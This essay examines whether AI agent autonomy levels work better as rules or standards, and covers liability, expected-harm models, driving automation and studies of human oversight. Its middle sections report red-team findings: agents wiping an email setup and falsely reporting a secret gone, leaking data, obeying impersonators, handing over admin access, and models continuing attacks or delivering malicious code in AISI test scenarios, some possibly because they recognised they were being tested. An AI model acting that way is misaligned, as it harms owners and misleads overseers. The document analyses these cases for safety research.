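Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, such as "citizens may vote from the age of 18", attaches a legal result to a fact that is easy to establish. A standard, such as "citizens may vote once they are mature enough", describes what lawmakers care about and leaves someone to judge each case.

A voting age of 18 misclassifies many people, since it excludes thoughtful 17-year-olds and admits some 40-year-olds who have never thought about politics. A maturity standard could in principle get every case right, but an official would have to assess each voter, and officials can be biased. In the United States, officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. Checking a birth certificate leaves much less room for bias. So even someone who thinks maturity should decide who votes has a good reason to prefer the cruder age test.

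Standards are better where no simple measurement captures what lawmakers want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott contrasts speed limits with rules against careless driving. People can drive carelessly in too many ways for any one measurement to cover, so traffic law usually has both. Endicott also points out that lawmakers rarely ban driving on "bald" tires. They either specify a tread depth or rely on the general ban on careless driving, because little is gained by having a court decide how worn a tire must be to count as bald.

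A standard can also leave people unsure what the law requires until after they have acted. Endicott discusses *Garner v Burr*, an English case from 1951 about a man who pulled a chicken coop on iron wheels along a road. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tires. Everyone involved knew what "vehicle" meant, but the magistrates didn't think the coop was one and the appeal court did. Assessors could likewise disagree about which actions are "consequential" under a rule about approving an agent's consequential actions.

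*Marry Me a Little*, an article about how much precision law needs, argues that categories with sharp boundaries sacrifice some formal justice, which roughly means treating like cases alike. For example, two people born a day apart are alike in every way that matters for voting, but if an election falls on the older one's 18th birthday, only that person may vote.

### Smooth and bumpy laws

An arbitrary line does little damage if little depends on it. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber 2016) builds on a distinction from *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (Kolber 2014). A law is smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result. It is bumpy if a small change in the facts can cause a large change in the result.

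US federal mandatory minimum sentences for cocaine trafficking jump at set weights. According to the forum post *Brackets are a bad way to regulate*, there is no mandatory minimum below 500 grams, a five-year minimum from 500 grams and a ten-year minimum from five kilograms. One more gram can therefore add five years to the minimum. Kolber accepts that law must draw difficult lines, but argues that judges could give people who barely cross one a sentence that better reflects their culpability or dangerousness.

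Suppose a regulator wants companies to insure agents that can spend money without approval. A bumpy rule might require $1 million of insurance for any agent that can spend at least $1,000 a day. A smooth rule might require $1,000 of insurance for each dollar the agent can spend per day. Both rules require the same amount at the threshold. But if an assessor overestimates an agent's daily limit of $995 by $10, the company has to buy $1 million of insurance it doesn't need under the bumpy rule, and only $10,000 too much under the smooth rule.

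The smooth rule works here because dollars come in equal units. Autonomy levels don't, so a regulator would have to decide how far apart the levels are before requiring insurance "in proportion to level." Some decisions are also hard to make gradual. A person is either allowed to vote or not, and a company either releases an agent or doesn't, although a regulator can attach lighter or heavier conditions to the release.

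Smooth rules also have a drawback that follows from Schelling's argument. If each small increase in an agent's spending limit requires only a little more insurance, there is no obvious point at which a company should stop raising it. A sharp line is better for stopping everyone at the same place, although a smooth rule is good for matching burdens to risks.

### Two autonomy lines as conventions

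A conventional line is likely to work if people find it more obvious than the alternatives and an outsider can check who has crossed it. The line should also be public, so that people can plan around it. Mistakes close to it should do little harm, because some are inevitable. Finally, moving it should require effort, such as a vote in parliament, or carry a penalty, such as a loss of trust. Otherwise people will move it whenever it gets in their way. The voting age does well on all these counts. Everyone knows their birthday, a few wrongly excluded voters hardly ever change a result, and politicians have to change the law in public to move the line.

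"A human approves each consequential action" is quite a good line by these criteria. The word "each" makes it easy to state and prevents bargaining over what percentage of actions need approval. An outsider can check the agent's logs to see whether a person approved a given payment. The weak point is "consequential", a standard that takes judgment to apply. A published list of actions, like the triggers OpenAI uses for Codex, would bring the line closer to a rule, though the list would miss some dangerous actions.

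Leaving a harmful action off the list of actions that need a user's approval is worse than including a harmless one, because the agent might delete a company's records, whereas an unnecessary request only makes the user click once more. That is a reason to include doubtful cases, at least until users get so many requests that they stop reading them. The list should also be public, because a company could probably remove three items from a private list without attracting the attention it would get for announcing that it was abandoning approval.

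The rule "the agent may not run code it wrote" draws an obvious line. It is also fairly easy to check, because an inspector can look for the component that runs the code. There are still borderline cases, since a spreadsheet formula is arguably code, and so is a database query. If a regulator counts a formula as code, the rule blocks an agent from adding up a column of figures, which is useful and almost always harmless.

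But the most serious problem with the code line is that developers have already crossed it. Schelling expected that once an army used nuclear weapons in a limited war, the main inhibition against them might disappear, and that the tacit agreement would be weaker in the next war. Nobody tries to ban bows and arrows for killing people, because everybody already expects armies to use them if expedient. Agents that write and run code are now in a similar position. A government could still ban such agents, but it couldn't rely on companies' expectations of one another to help enforce the ban.

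Drawing the line at running code outside an isolated environment would fit current practice better, but isolation comes in degrees, so a regulator would have to say which kinds count.

### Exact thresholds that are still conventional

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to replace verbal descriptions of levels with numbers. (The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by how much energy they use.) The Autonomous AI scale, or AAI, runs from fixed automation at AAI-0 to full AGI at AAI-4, with superintelligence above that. It scores a system from 0 to 1 on ten properties, and each level has minimum scores. These are some of the defaults:

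| Property | AAI-2, "self-improving AI" | AAI-3, "baby AGI" | AAI-4, "full AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Generality | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Use of tools | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Coordination | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

To score autonomy, an assessor counts the actions *a* that the system takes on each task without interruption, divides by a cap *H*, and counts any result above 1 as 1. The raw score *r* is the average over all tasks:

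*r* = average of min(*a*/*H*, 1).

The assessor then rescales *r* between a baseline *L* and a target *U*:

*A* = (*r* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), with results below 0 or above 1 cut off.

Suppose an agent takes 40 uninterrupted actions on every task. If *H* is 50, *L* is 0 and *U* is 1, it scores 0.8, which is enough autonomy for AAI-3. If *H* is 100, the same agent scores 0.4, which is too low even for AAI-2. If *H* is 50 but the assessor chooses a stronger baseline, with *L* at 0.3, the same agent scores about 0.71, which is enough for AAI-2 but not AAI-3.

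Even with *H*, *L* and *U* fixed, the cut-offs remain conventional. With *H* at 50, an agent that takes 37 uninterrupted actions per task scores 0.74 and one that takes 38 scores 0.76. The extra action puts the second agent above the AAI-3 cut-off for autonomy, but nobody has gained or lost any form of control over it. AAI-2 requires a system to keep at least 80% of its baseline performance for seven days while its environment changes and no human patches it. A test of six or eight days would show much the same thing, though a week is an obvious period to choose.

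The scores are also hard to compare across levels. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95, while AAI-1 requires only 0.5. The two thresholds are consistent because AAI-0 systems are scored on scripted workflows and AAI-1 systems on less predictable tasks. But an outsider can learn very little from a score of 0.95 without knowing what the tasks were.

Chojecki calls the levels "intentionally coarse" and doesn't claim to have found natural breaks. The thresholds are defaults that people in a particular field may tighten, and an optional continuous score tracks progress between levels. Assessors also have to publish *L* and *U* and keep them fixed for a set period, which is how a good convention should work. It is less clear whether the scale would work in practice, because Chojecki tested no real agents and left the benchmark for later work.

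### Gaming, false precision and drift

Developers may design agents to fall just below a line. *Brackets are a bad way to regulate* argues that thresholds reward people for doing the bare minimum to qualify. If heavier duties began once an agent took ten actions without asking its user anything, a developer could make it ask a trivial question after every ninth action.

A cluster of agents just below the line isn't always bad. If companies add a real approval step to avoid a stricter duty, the duty has worked, even if the cluster is its only visible effect. Clustering is a problem when the rule measures a poor substitute for what the regulator cares about, such as the number of questions an agent asks instead of how much control people have over it. A rule whose duties increase gradually would reduce the reward for gaming. A regulator could also back up the rule with a standard, much as a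 driver below the speed limit can still be guilty of careless driving. That would bring back some uncertainty, but mainly for companies that design around the rule.

Another objection is that numbers look more precise than they are. An autonomy score of 0.76 might easily have been 0.72 on another set of tasks. Chojecki asks assessors to report confidence intervals, which helps, but someone must still decide what to do with an agent whose interval runs from 0.72 to 0.80 when the threshold is 0.75. If the threshold triggers a safety duty, one reasonable rule is to apply the duty unless the whole interval lies below 0.75. Uncertainty then counts against the company, which gives it a reason to pay for better measurements. This rule deals with errors in the score, but people may still assume that the danger begins at 0.75.

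A line that everyone knows is arbitrary is also easier to move. A company that wants 0.8 instead of 0.75 can fairly say that nobody has shown why 0.75 is right. The reply "If not here, where?" works well when a line has few alternatives, as the river does, but 0.75 has dozens. So this objection is stronger against numerical thresholds than against lines such as "each" or "never", where any retreat is obvious. A threshold can also be hard to move when the people it restricts can't change it themselves. For example, voters and politicians argue about lowering the voting age to 16, but a 17-year-old can't lower it alone.

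### What current rules do with autonomy

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it contains no numbered levels. The European Commission explained in February 2025 guidelines that the phrase requires some independence from human involvement. This excludes systems designed to work only with full manual human involvement, but a system can still qualify if a person types in the inputs and it produces an output by itself. The phrase therefore sets a single low threshold for whether software can count as AI.

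The EU AI Act's strictest duties for permitted systems depend mainly on what a system is used for. A system that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if it does very little by itself. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard an output, intervene or stop the system. Under the Act's standard, these oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the level of autonomy and the context.

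The same article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a high-risk remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions, for example in law enforcement. Requiring a human check differs in kind from requiring none. The number two is partly conventional, since three people would catch a few more mistakes, but it is easy to remember and verify.

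The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, including the one on oversight. They now begin in December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Starting dates are among the most conventional kinds of line. Changing these required an act of the EU's legislature, but that requirement did not keep them fixed.

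Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This framework also has no numbered scale. The authority advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. Each organization chooses its own lines, which suits organizations with very different agents but leaves outsiders with no common line to watch.

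Proposals to tie liability to autonomy levels would give the boundaries more weight. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the closest model, although it doesn't use SAE's levels. While an authorized self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a designated company is responsible to the regulator. The immunity ends once the car has asked the person to take over and a transition period has passed.

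A legislature could extend this idea to AI agents by holding users liable for harm at the operator level and developers liable at the observer level. This has some logic, because an observer can't refuse a harmful action. But if all the liability moved at the boundary between approver and observer, a small change in the user's role could shift the whole loss. A developer facing a possible claim of $1 million could move all of it to users by adding one approval request that they always accept. Courts could instead divide the loss according to how much control each side really had, which would remove most of the reward for adding such a request. Under that standard, though, the developer and the user might not learn their shares until after the harm was done.

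## Does risk rise at the boundaries?

Tying liability or extra testing to autonomy levels makes most sense if an agent's expected harm rises sharply from one level to the next. Mitchell and colleagues, who considered how autonomy affects 14 values, think risk rises with autonomy. Morris and colleagues think it depends on capability as well, and people who prefer several scales think it depends largely on reach. We can compare these views by splitting expected harm into four factors:

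*H* = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

*N* is the number of consequential actions the agent takes, *e* is the share of those actions that are errors, *c* is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from an error that nobody catches. The user's role mainly affects *c*. The model is the biggest influence on *e*, and reach is the biggest influence on *L*. An autonomy level is therefore direct evidence about only one of the four factors.

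### Two errors in two hundred actions

Suppose an agent takes 200 consequential actions and gets 1% of them wrong, or two in total. A careful approver who catches 60% of errors leaves 0.8 on average, while a careless one who catches 5% leaves 1.9. An observer who always notices too late to use the off-switch leaves both. The expected harm then depends on how much damage each remaining error does.

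| User | Errors left | At $10 each | At $1,000 each | At $10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approver (level 4) | 0.8 | $8 | $800 | $8,000 |
| Careless approver (level 4) | 1.9 | $19 | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| Observer (level 5) | 2 | $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

The two approvers are at the same autonomy level but differ by 1.1 errors, eleven times the difference between the careless approver and the observer. Expected harm depends even more on the cost of an error. Replacing the careful approver with an observer multiplies expected harm by 2.5, while raising the cost of an error from $10 to $10,000 multiplies it by 1,000. An approver would have to catch 99.9% of errors to offset that thousandfold increase.

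These numbers are invented, and the user's role would look more important if the costs ranged only from $10 to $20. But real agents differ enormously in what their mistakes cost, as the calendar and payments agents did.

A defender of levels can fairly point out that the factors multiply, so the user's role matters most when errors are expensive. Losing the careful approver adds $12 to expected harm when an error costs $10, and $12,000 when it costs $10,000. A regulator who knows that an agent can make large payments has good reason to ask about the user's role next.

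The user's role can also affect the other factors. An agent that never waits for approval might take 1,000 actions a day instead of 200. It would then leave ten errors a day, compared with 0.8 for the careful approver's agent. Unnoticed errors may also lead to further errors, which raises *L*. Both effects make the step to level 5 larger, although a daily limit on actions would remove the first without giving the user any new role.

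Even a large gap in harm between a careful approver and an observer doesn't show that harm jumps at the boundary. Suppose the user stops 75% of the errors that the agent brings to them. An agent that brings 80% of its errors to the user leaves 0.8, one that brings 40% leaves 1.4, and one that brings 10% leaves 1.85. At level 5 the agent brings none and leaves 2. Expected harm rises linearly as the agent brings fewer errors to the user, including at level 5, so the boundary fails the risk test. Harm seems to jump only if we compare an agent that asks about most things with one that never asks. The rise is no longer linear if a few actions cause most of the harm, and some evidence suggests that they do.

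### A million tool calls

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software. Each call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The company's own model, Claude, scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could do substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it seemed to be working independently. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

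| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that computer systems are running properly | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Hiding back doors in software to steal access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

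The status checks and the chemicals show that autonomy and risk can differ sharply, with one high and the other low. Across all the clusters, Anthropic found that most actions were low-risk, while autonomy varied more widely. It also found a small number of actions that were high in both.

The table doesn't show that autonomy makes agents safer. Risk does tend to fall as autonomy rises in the ten clusters that the study lists as examples, but the researchers picked those clusters for scoring high on either risk or autonomy, which can create this pattern by itself. If we picked people for being either very tall or very rich, the tall ones would tend to be poorer than the rest, even if height and wealth were unrelated.

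The sparse region could also fit Mitchell and colleagues' view, because people may closely supervise work that they think would be dangerous to leave to an agent. Suppose one owner leaves the $10 agent unattended and carefully approves what the $10,000 agent does. The unattended agent causes $20 of expected harm and the supervised one $8,000. Autonomy then appears to reduce harm, even though removing the approver from the second agent would multiply its expected harm by 2.5.

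The risk score also measures what could happen if an action goes wrong, which is closer to *L* than to *H*. It doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes or people catch them. So although the study is good evidence about what people use autonomous agents for, it is weak evidence about how autonomy affects expected harm.

Anthropic treats the scores as comparisons between actions rather than precise measurements, and its staff couldn't check them against the underlying data for privacy reasons. The scores cover single calls, so they can miss harm that builds up over several steps. For example, reading a customer list and emailing a stranger may each look harmless. The researchers also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. They think many of the riskiest clusters were security tests, and they don't know whether anyone executed the cryptocurrency trades. They left out clusters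 with too few calls or customers, which might include some of the most dangerous uses. An autonomy score of 8 doesn't correspond to any of the five user roles, so the data can't show what happens at a boundary between them.

### The few actions that carry most of the harm

The 0.8% of calls that seemed irreversible, about 8,000 in the sample, probably account for a much larger share of the expected harm. Suppose that a mistake costs $10 if people can undo the action and $10,000 if they can't, and that agents make mistakes equally often with both kinds. Out of 1,000 mistakes, eight would be irreversible and cost $80,000, or 89% of the total, while the other 992 would cost $9,920.

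An approver who sees only the irreversible actions gets one or two requests for every 200 actions. If the approver stops 75% of the mistakes among them, expected harm falls by two-thirds. Reviewing the other 198 or so just as carefully would remove only another 8% of the original expected harm.

This is the best case for saying that risk changes markedly between approver and observer. The first one or two requests remove most of the harm, so the change is concentrated next to the boundary. But they do so only if the agent, or a list of triggers, picks out the right actions. If the choice is random, expected harm again falls in a straight line, and one or two requests in 200 remove almost none of it. So for the same payments agent, the boundary can pass or fail the risk test depending on how well the list is chosen.

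### Low autonomy and wide reach

A low level doesn't guarantee that an agent is harmless either. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of driving automation to AI agents and robots that work with people.

| Level | Name | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | A factory arm that repeats a fixed sequence of movements |
| 1 | Support | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
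| 2 | Occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles |
| 3 | Limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if something unexpected happens |
| 4 | Full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot that works alone inside a fence and that supervisors can override |
| 5 | Full autonomy | A system that plans a farm's planting, irrigation and harvests without oversight |

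*Agents of Chaos*, which Mirsky co-wrote, puts its six agents at level 2, the same level as the vacuum cleaner. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines, but they had email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations and access to the chat platform Discord. They could also run any shell command (a typed instruction that controls a computer) and rewrite their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail and found at least ten significant security breaches.

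In one case, a researcher emailed a secret to someone else's agent and then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped the whole email setup it ran for its owner and reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Another agent refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails, but disclosed the number when the stranger asked for the entire email.

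Impersonation caused even more trouble. A researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner, opened a new private channel and persuaded the agent to delete its memory files and hand over administrative access. Someone else used the same trick to make an agent send a false accusation to its whole mailing list. The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to forge an email's sender, however the researcher framed the request.

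These cases fit poorly with a simple link between autonomy and risk because the agents rarely acted on their own initiative. People started most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to work autonomously. Much of the damage came from obeying the wrong person. Before wiping the email setup, the agent asked for approval and then double-checked, but it asked the researcher who wanted the message gone. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, this researcher was the agent's user because the request was theirs, so a user had approved the consequential action, although the owner found out only afterwards.

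The owner would presumably have said no, so the case is decent evidence for requiring the owner's approval. It is also evidence that an agent's level is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Agents of Chaos* describes the agents as taking actions suited to level 4 with a level 2 understanding. A robot vacuum with equally poor judgment might do little harm, because it can do much less.

Mirsky's scale even gives a reason to expect harm to decrease from level 2 to level 3. A level 3 agent can detect when to hand control to a person, so it should make fewer serious mistakes than an otherwise similar level 2 agent.

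Mirsky also points out that the person's instruction can be the mistake. A guide dog learns to refuse when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car, and Mirsky argues that AI teammates sometimes need the same freedom. The formula for *H* counts people only as catching errors, but they can also cause them. An agent that could tell its owner from an impostor, and refused the impostor's orders, would be more independent and safer. An agent that refused good orders because it misjudged the situation would be less safe.

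*Agents of Chaos* didn't try to estimate how often such failures happen. One counterexample shows that a vulnerability exists, but it doesn't give a value for *e* or *c*. The software was also at an early stage. The researchers didn't run the same agents under closer supervision to see how much harm that would have prevented.

### The same scenario with different models

Models can behave very differently even when they have the same freedom to act. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from that July in which an AI model had attacked a real software project during a security test. They gave seven models the same summary of the work so far and let them continue with simulated tools. Six continued the attack at least some of the time, and one never did.

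They also put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. The most aggressive model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the next in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer, including two that never did. These rates differ by much more than the factor of 2.5 between the careful approver and the observer. But attack rates in difficult security exercises aren't ordinary error rates, so one can't use 60% as *e* in the formula. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that some newer models often recognized the scenarios as tests of their behavior, so their low rates may make them look safer than they are.

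An assessor probably can't predict *e* from a model's capability, and so has to measure it for the model in question. In a separate analysis of how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributed much of the behavior to how developers train each model.

### Other things equal

Mitchell and colleagues could reply that none of this tests their claim, which could be that the same agent becomes riskier when people have less say over it, other things being equal. The chemicals and the status checks are different tasks, the vacuum cleaner and the email agents differ in what they can affect, and the AISI comparison changes the model.

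In this form the claim is probably true of most agents. If *c* falls while *N*, *e* and *L* stay the same, *H* has to rise. One exception is an agent that blocks a stolen bank card within a second, because waiting an hour for approval would allow more theft, and the formula leaves out harm from failing to act.

But the claim is also much weaker in this form. It doesn't imply that the increase is large, and with the careless approver it was only about 5%. It also doesn't help much with comparing different agents, which regulators usually have to do. Other things equal, a long flight is more dangerous than a short one, but a long flight in an airliner is probably safer than a short one in a homemade glider.

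Other things often aren't equal, because careful developers compensate. Feng and colleagues suggest that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that careful development may be justified in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world. A developer who follows this advice raises the level but also cuts *L*, and the resulting agent may well be safer than a level 4 agent with access to a bank account. A careless developer might remove the approvals and change nothing else. That developer has good reason to stop and think because risk increases with autonomy, but this general rule gives a regulator little reason to assume that every level 5 agent is more dangerous than every level 4 agent.

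### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test the claim directly by giving the same model, tools and tasks to many people and randomly assigning each person one of the five user roles. The agent would work on copies of real systems with play money. The tasks would include traps, such as an invoice with an altered account number, so that the researchers would know which actions were errors. Someone who didn't know the user's role would add up the damage. The researchers should record *N*, *e*, *c* and *L* separately to see whether the role affects risk mainly through *c*.

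Such a study could be small if approvers are careful. If errors occur independently, researchers would need about 15 runs of 200 actions for each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.8 and 2 errors per run. Detecting a difference between 1.9 and 2 would take about 3,000 runs for each role. In practice, they would need more runs because users differ and the most serious errors are rare.

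Comparing the five roles would still show only that some levels are more dangerous than others. To test whether harm jumps at a boundary, the researchers would also have to vary how often a level 4 agent asks for approval. One version might ask about every consequential action, and others about half, a tenth or a hundredth of them, chosen at random or by how serious a mistake would be. If harm rises evenly as requests become rarer, the boundary with level 5 is conventional with respect to risk, but if most of the rise comes when the last few requests disappear, the boundary marks a real jump in risk for that agent.

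Repeating the experiment with a second model and a narrower set of tools would show how the effect of the user's role compares with the effects of the model and the tools it can use. Researchers could save money by having AI models play the users, but they wouldn't learn how often real people click "yes" without reading.

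## Does human oversight change in kind at the boundaries?

A form of human control can disappear at a boundary even if expected harm rises smoothly across it. For example, a user who moves from approver to observer loses the power to refuse individual actions. But that power protects nobody if people never use it, so it matters whether oversight changes in kind in practice as well as on paper. Researchers have studied human oversight in practice for longer in cars and control rooms than in AI agents.

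### Who has to notice the child in the road

At SAE level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, while at level 3 the driver can look away until the car prompts them to take over. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, the human has "no obligation" to monitor the road or supervise a level 3 feature while it is driving, although a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving.

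The change from level 2 to level 3 is a difference in kind because either the driver or the car has to be responsible for noticing hazards at every moment. Even if a carmaker designed a halfway level, where the driver looks up every ten seconds, one of them would still be responsible for noticing a child who runs into the road between two looks. In SAE International's *J3016* (2021), features at levels 1 and 2 detect and respond to only some objects and events, while features from level 3 upward have to handle all of them.

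*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driver studies, supports this view. It concludes that highly automated driving seems "markedly different" from driving with adaptive cruise control, because the driver can turn to other tasks. But adaptive cruise control is level 1, so the comparison skips level 2 and can't show exactly where the change happens. The review also found that, with both systems, drivers who did other tasks became less aware of the situation.

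Drivers may also blur the boundary from the level 2 side. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings about where drivers look. In some studies, they looked away from the road much more once partial automation was on. Carmakers don't simply trust drivers to keep watching; every level 2 system then on the road monitored its driver in some way, according to an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021).

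### When the driver doesn't answer

A well-known weakness of level 3 is that it allows people to stop watching but relies on them as a backup. A driver who is reading has to look up, work out what is happening and act, perhaps at motorway speed. Some research suggests that about seven seconds may be enough for a safe takeover. A UN regulation requires level 3 systems to allow at least ten, but neither is enough if the driver has fallen asleep.

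Some human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have concluded that level 3 isn't a sensible target as SAE defined it in 2016. They compare what different cars could do after asking the driver to take over. Suppose the driver fails to respond with probability *p*. Let *a* be the benefit when the driver takes over, *b* the benefit when the car brings itself to a safe stop, and *c* the cost when nobody is driving. A car that switches its automation off after a fixed time, whatever the driver does, has an expected value of

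*U*₁ = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pc*.

A car that keeps driving until the driver takes over, and otherwise brings itself to a safe stop, has an expected value of

*U*₂ = (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*.

The second design is better by *p*(*b* + *c*), which is positive as long as some drivers fail to respond. If *a* is 1, *c* is 100 and one driver in 100 doesn't respond, *U*₁ is slightly below zero, because the harm from one failure outweighs the benefit of the other 99 takeovers. A car could also let the driver decline the request, and then stop safely. That would help drivers who are awake but don't feel able to take over, though it wouldn't help those who are asleep.

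The same researchers argue that SAE should either change level 3 to include the safer design or add a level between 3 and 4. Their argument shows that a car can take over watching the road but leave the driver with another job, which becomes harder as a result. It doesn't show that the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is conventional.

### What SAE's text now requires

The 2021 edition partly answers this objection. SAE International requires a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals the user to take over. Some level 3 features can also reach safety by themselves in certain conditions, such as when the car can pull onto a clear shoulder. The text also describes a "failure mitigation strategy", a separate function that stops the car in its path if the user still doesn't respond.

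Stopping in a lane is better than having nobody drive, but it can be dangerous on a busy motorway. If a carmaker guaranteed that the car would always get itself to safety, the system would be at level 4 by definition. Improving the backup at level 3 therefore brings the system closer to level 4.

In September 2026, SAE issued a new edition that keeps the six levels but rewrites their short descriptions, which SAE warns are not the definitions. Level 2 requires "continual driver supervision". At level 3, the human must drive after an alert or an "evident vehicle malfunction". A level 3 user may thus have to react to a burst tire without an alert, while a level 4 passenger could ignore it. Level 3 users no longer have to watch the road, but they may still have to pay some attention to the car.

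SAE also states that the document isn't a safety standard, and it still defines roles by what the design expects of people. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 therefore passes the oversight test as defined, but whether it passes in practice depends on drivers, many of whom may not know which role they have. Kim and colleagues found that the levels influence which cars people buy, but that the taxonomy isn't clear enough for its audience to understand. They add that proposing a clearly better one is far from straightforward.

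### Eighteen experiments on automation and failure

The driver's problem illustrates a more general trade-off in which automation helps while it works but leaves people less prepared for when it fails. In 2014, human-factors researchers combined 18 experiments from areas such as aviation and process control to test whether more automation makes both effects stronger. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

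The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the team used rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by results, treating differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means a higher degree of automation always went with a higher score, −1 means it always went with a lower one, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

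| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and, less consistently, made it feel easier. But people were worse at taking over when the automation failed. Awareness fell in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two.

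The trade-off was strongest in six experiments that crossed what the team called a critical boundary, between software that only gathers and analyzes information and software that also recommends or selects an action. In medicine, for example, a program that suggests a diagnosis falls before the boundary, and one that recommends a treatment falls after it. Across these six experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of what is going on when they choose actions themselves.

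The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. The results for individual experiments suggest that it depends on only two of the six, with taus of about −0.82 and −1. Members of the same team ran both, and the team singled out this boundary after seeing the data. A tau close to −1 also doesn't have to mean a large effect, because people could be reliably worse by only a small amount. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the team found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks. So people probably do lose something as software takes over more of the work, and there is some evidence that they lose more when it starts choosing actions.

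Later researchers disagree about how far such results apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the results can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can foresee from their parts. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about using it in design. The laboratory results are compatible with both positions.

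### The same boundary among agents

The critical boundary fits best between operator and collaborator on the user-role scale. An operator plans the work, whereas a collaborator's agent drafts a plan for the user to edit. The match is rough, because an operator's agent can already suggest search terms, which is a small choice of action. Approvers (level 4) and observers (level 5) are both well past this boundary because their agents choose nearly everything, so the 18 experiments can't show what happens between those two levels.

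At level 2, the user is a collaborator who can take over the agent's part of the work, which is supposed to be an advantage over being a consultant at level 3. But if the agent has been choosing the steps for an hour, the user may no longer understand the work well enough to continue it. People may start to lose the ability to use this control at level 2, even though the design doesn't remove it until level 3.

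Agents also fail differently from the automation in those experiments. When the automation broke down completely, people had to resume the task by hand. An agent that has misread a spreadsheet keeps working and delivers a neat report, so its user first has to notice the mistake. But users of agents often have more time than drivers. A programmer who distrusts a change to some code can spend an afternoon reading it, as long as the agent hasn't already released it to customers.

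### Approving less and interrupting more

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Experienced users chose full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.

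The study found a related pattern among businesses and developers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are probably upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

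This could mean that oversight erodes as people get used to the agent and stop checking, which leaves them least involved in the work that is hardest to get right. Anthropic favors the interpretation that oversight changes form, with experienced users watching the work and stepping in when necessary. There is some support for this in a sample of 500,000 cases for which the company had its model, Claude, infer why people interrupted. The most common reason Claude identified, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which suggests that those users were following what the agent did.

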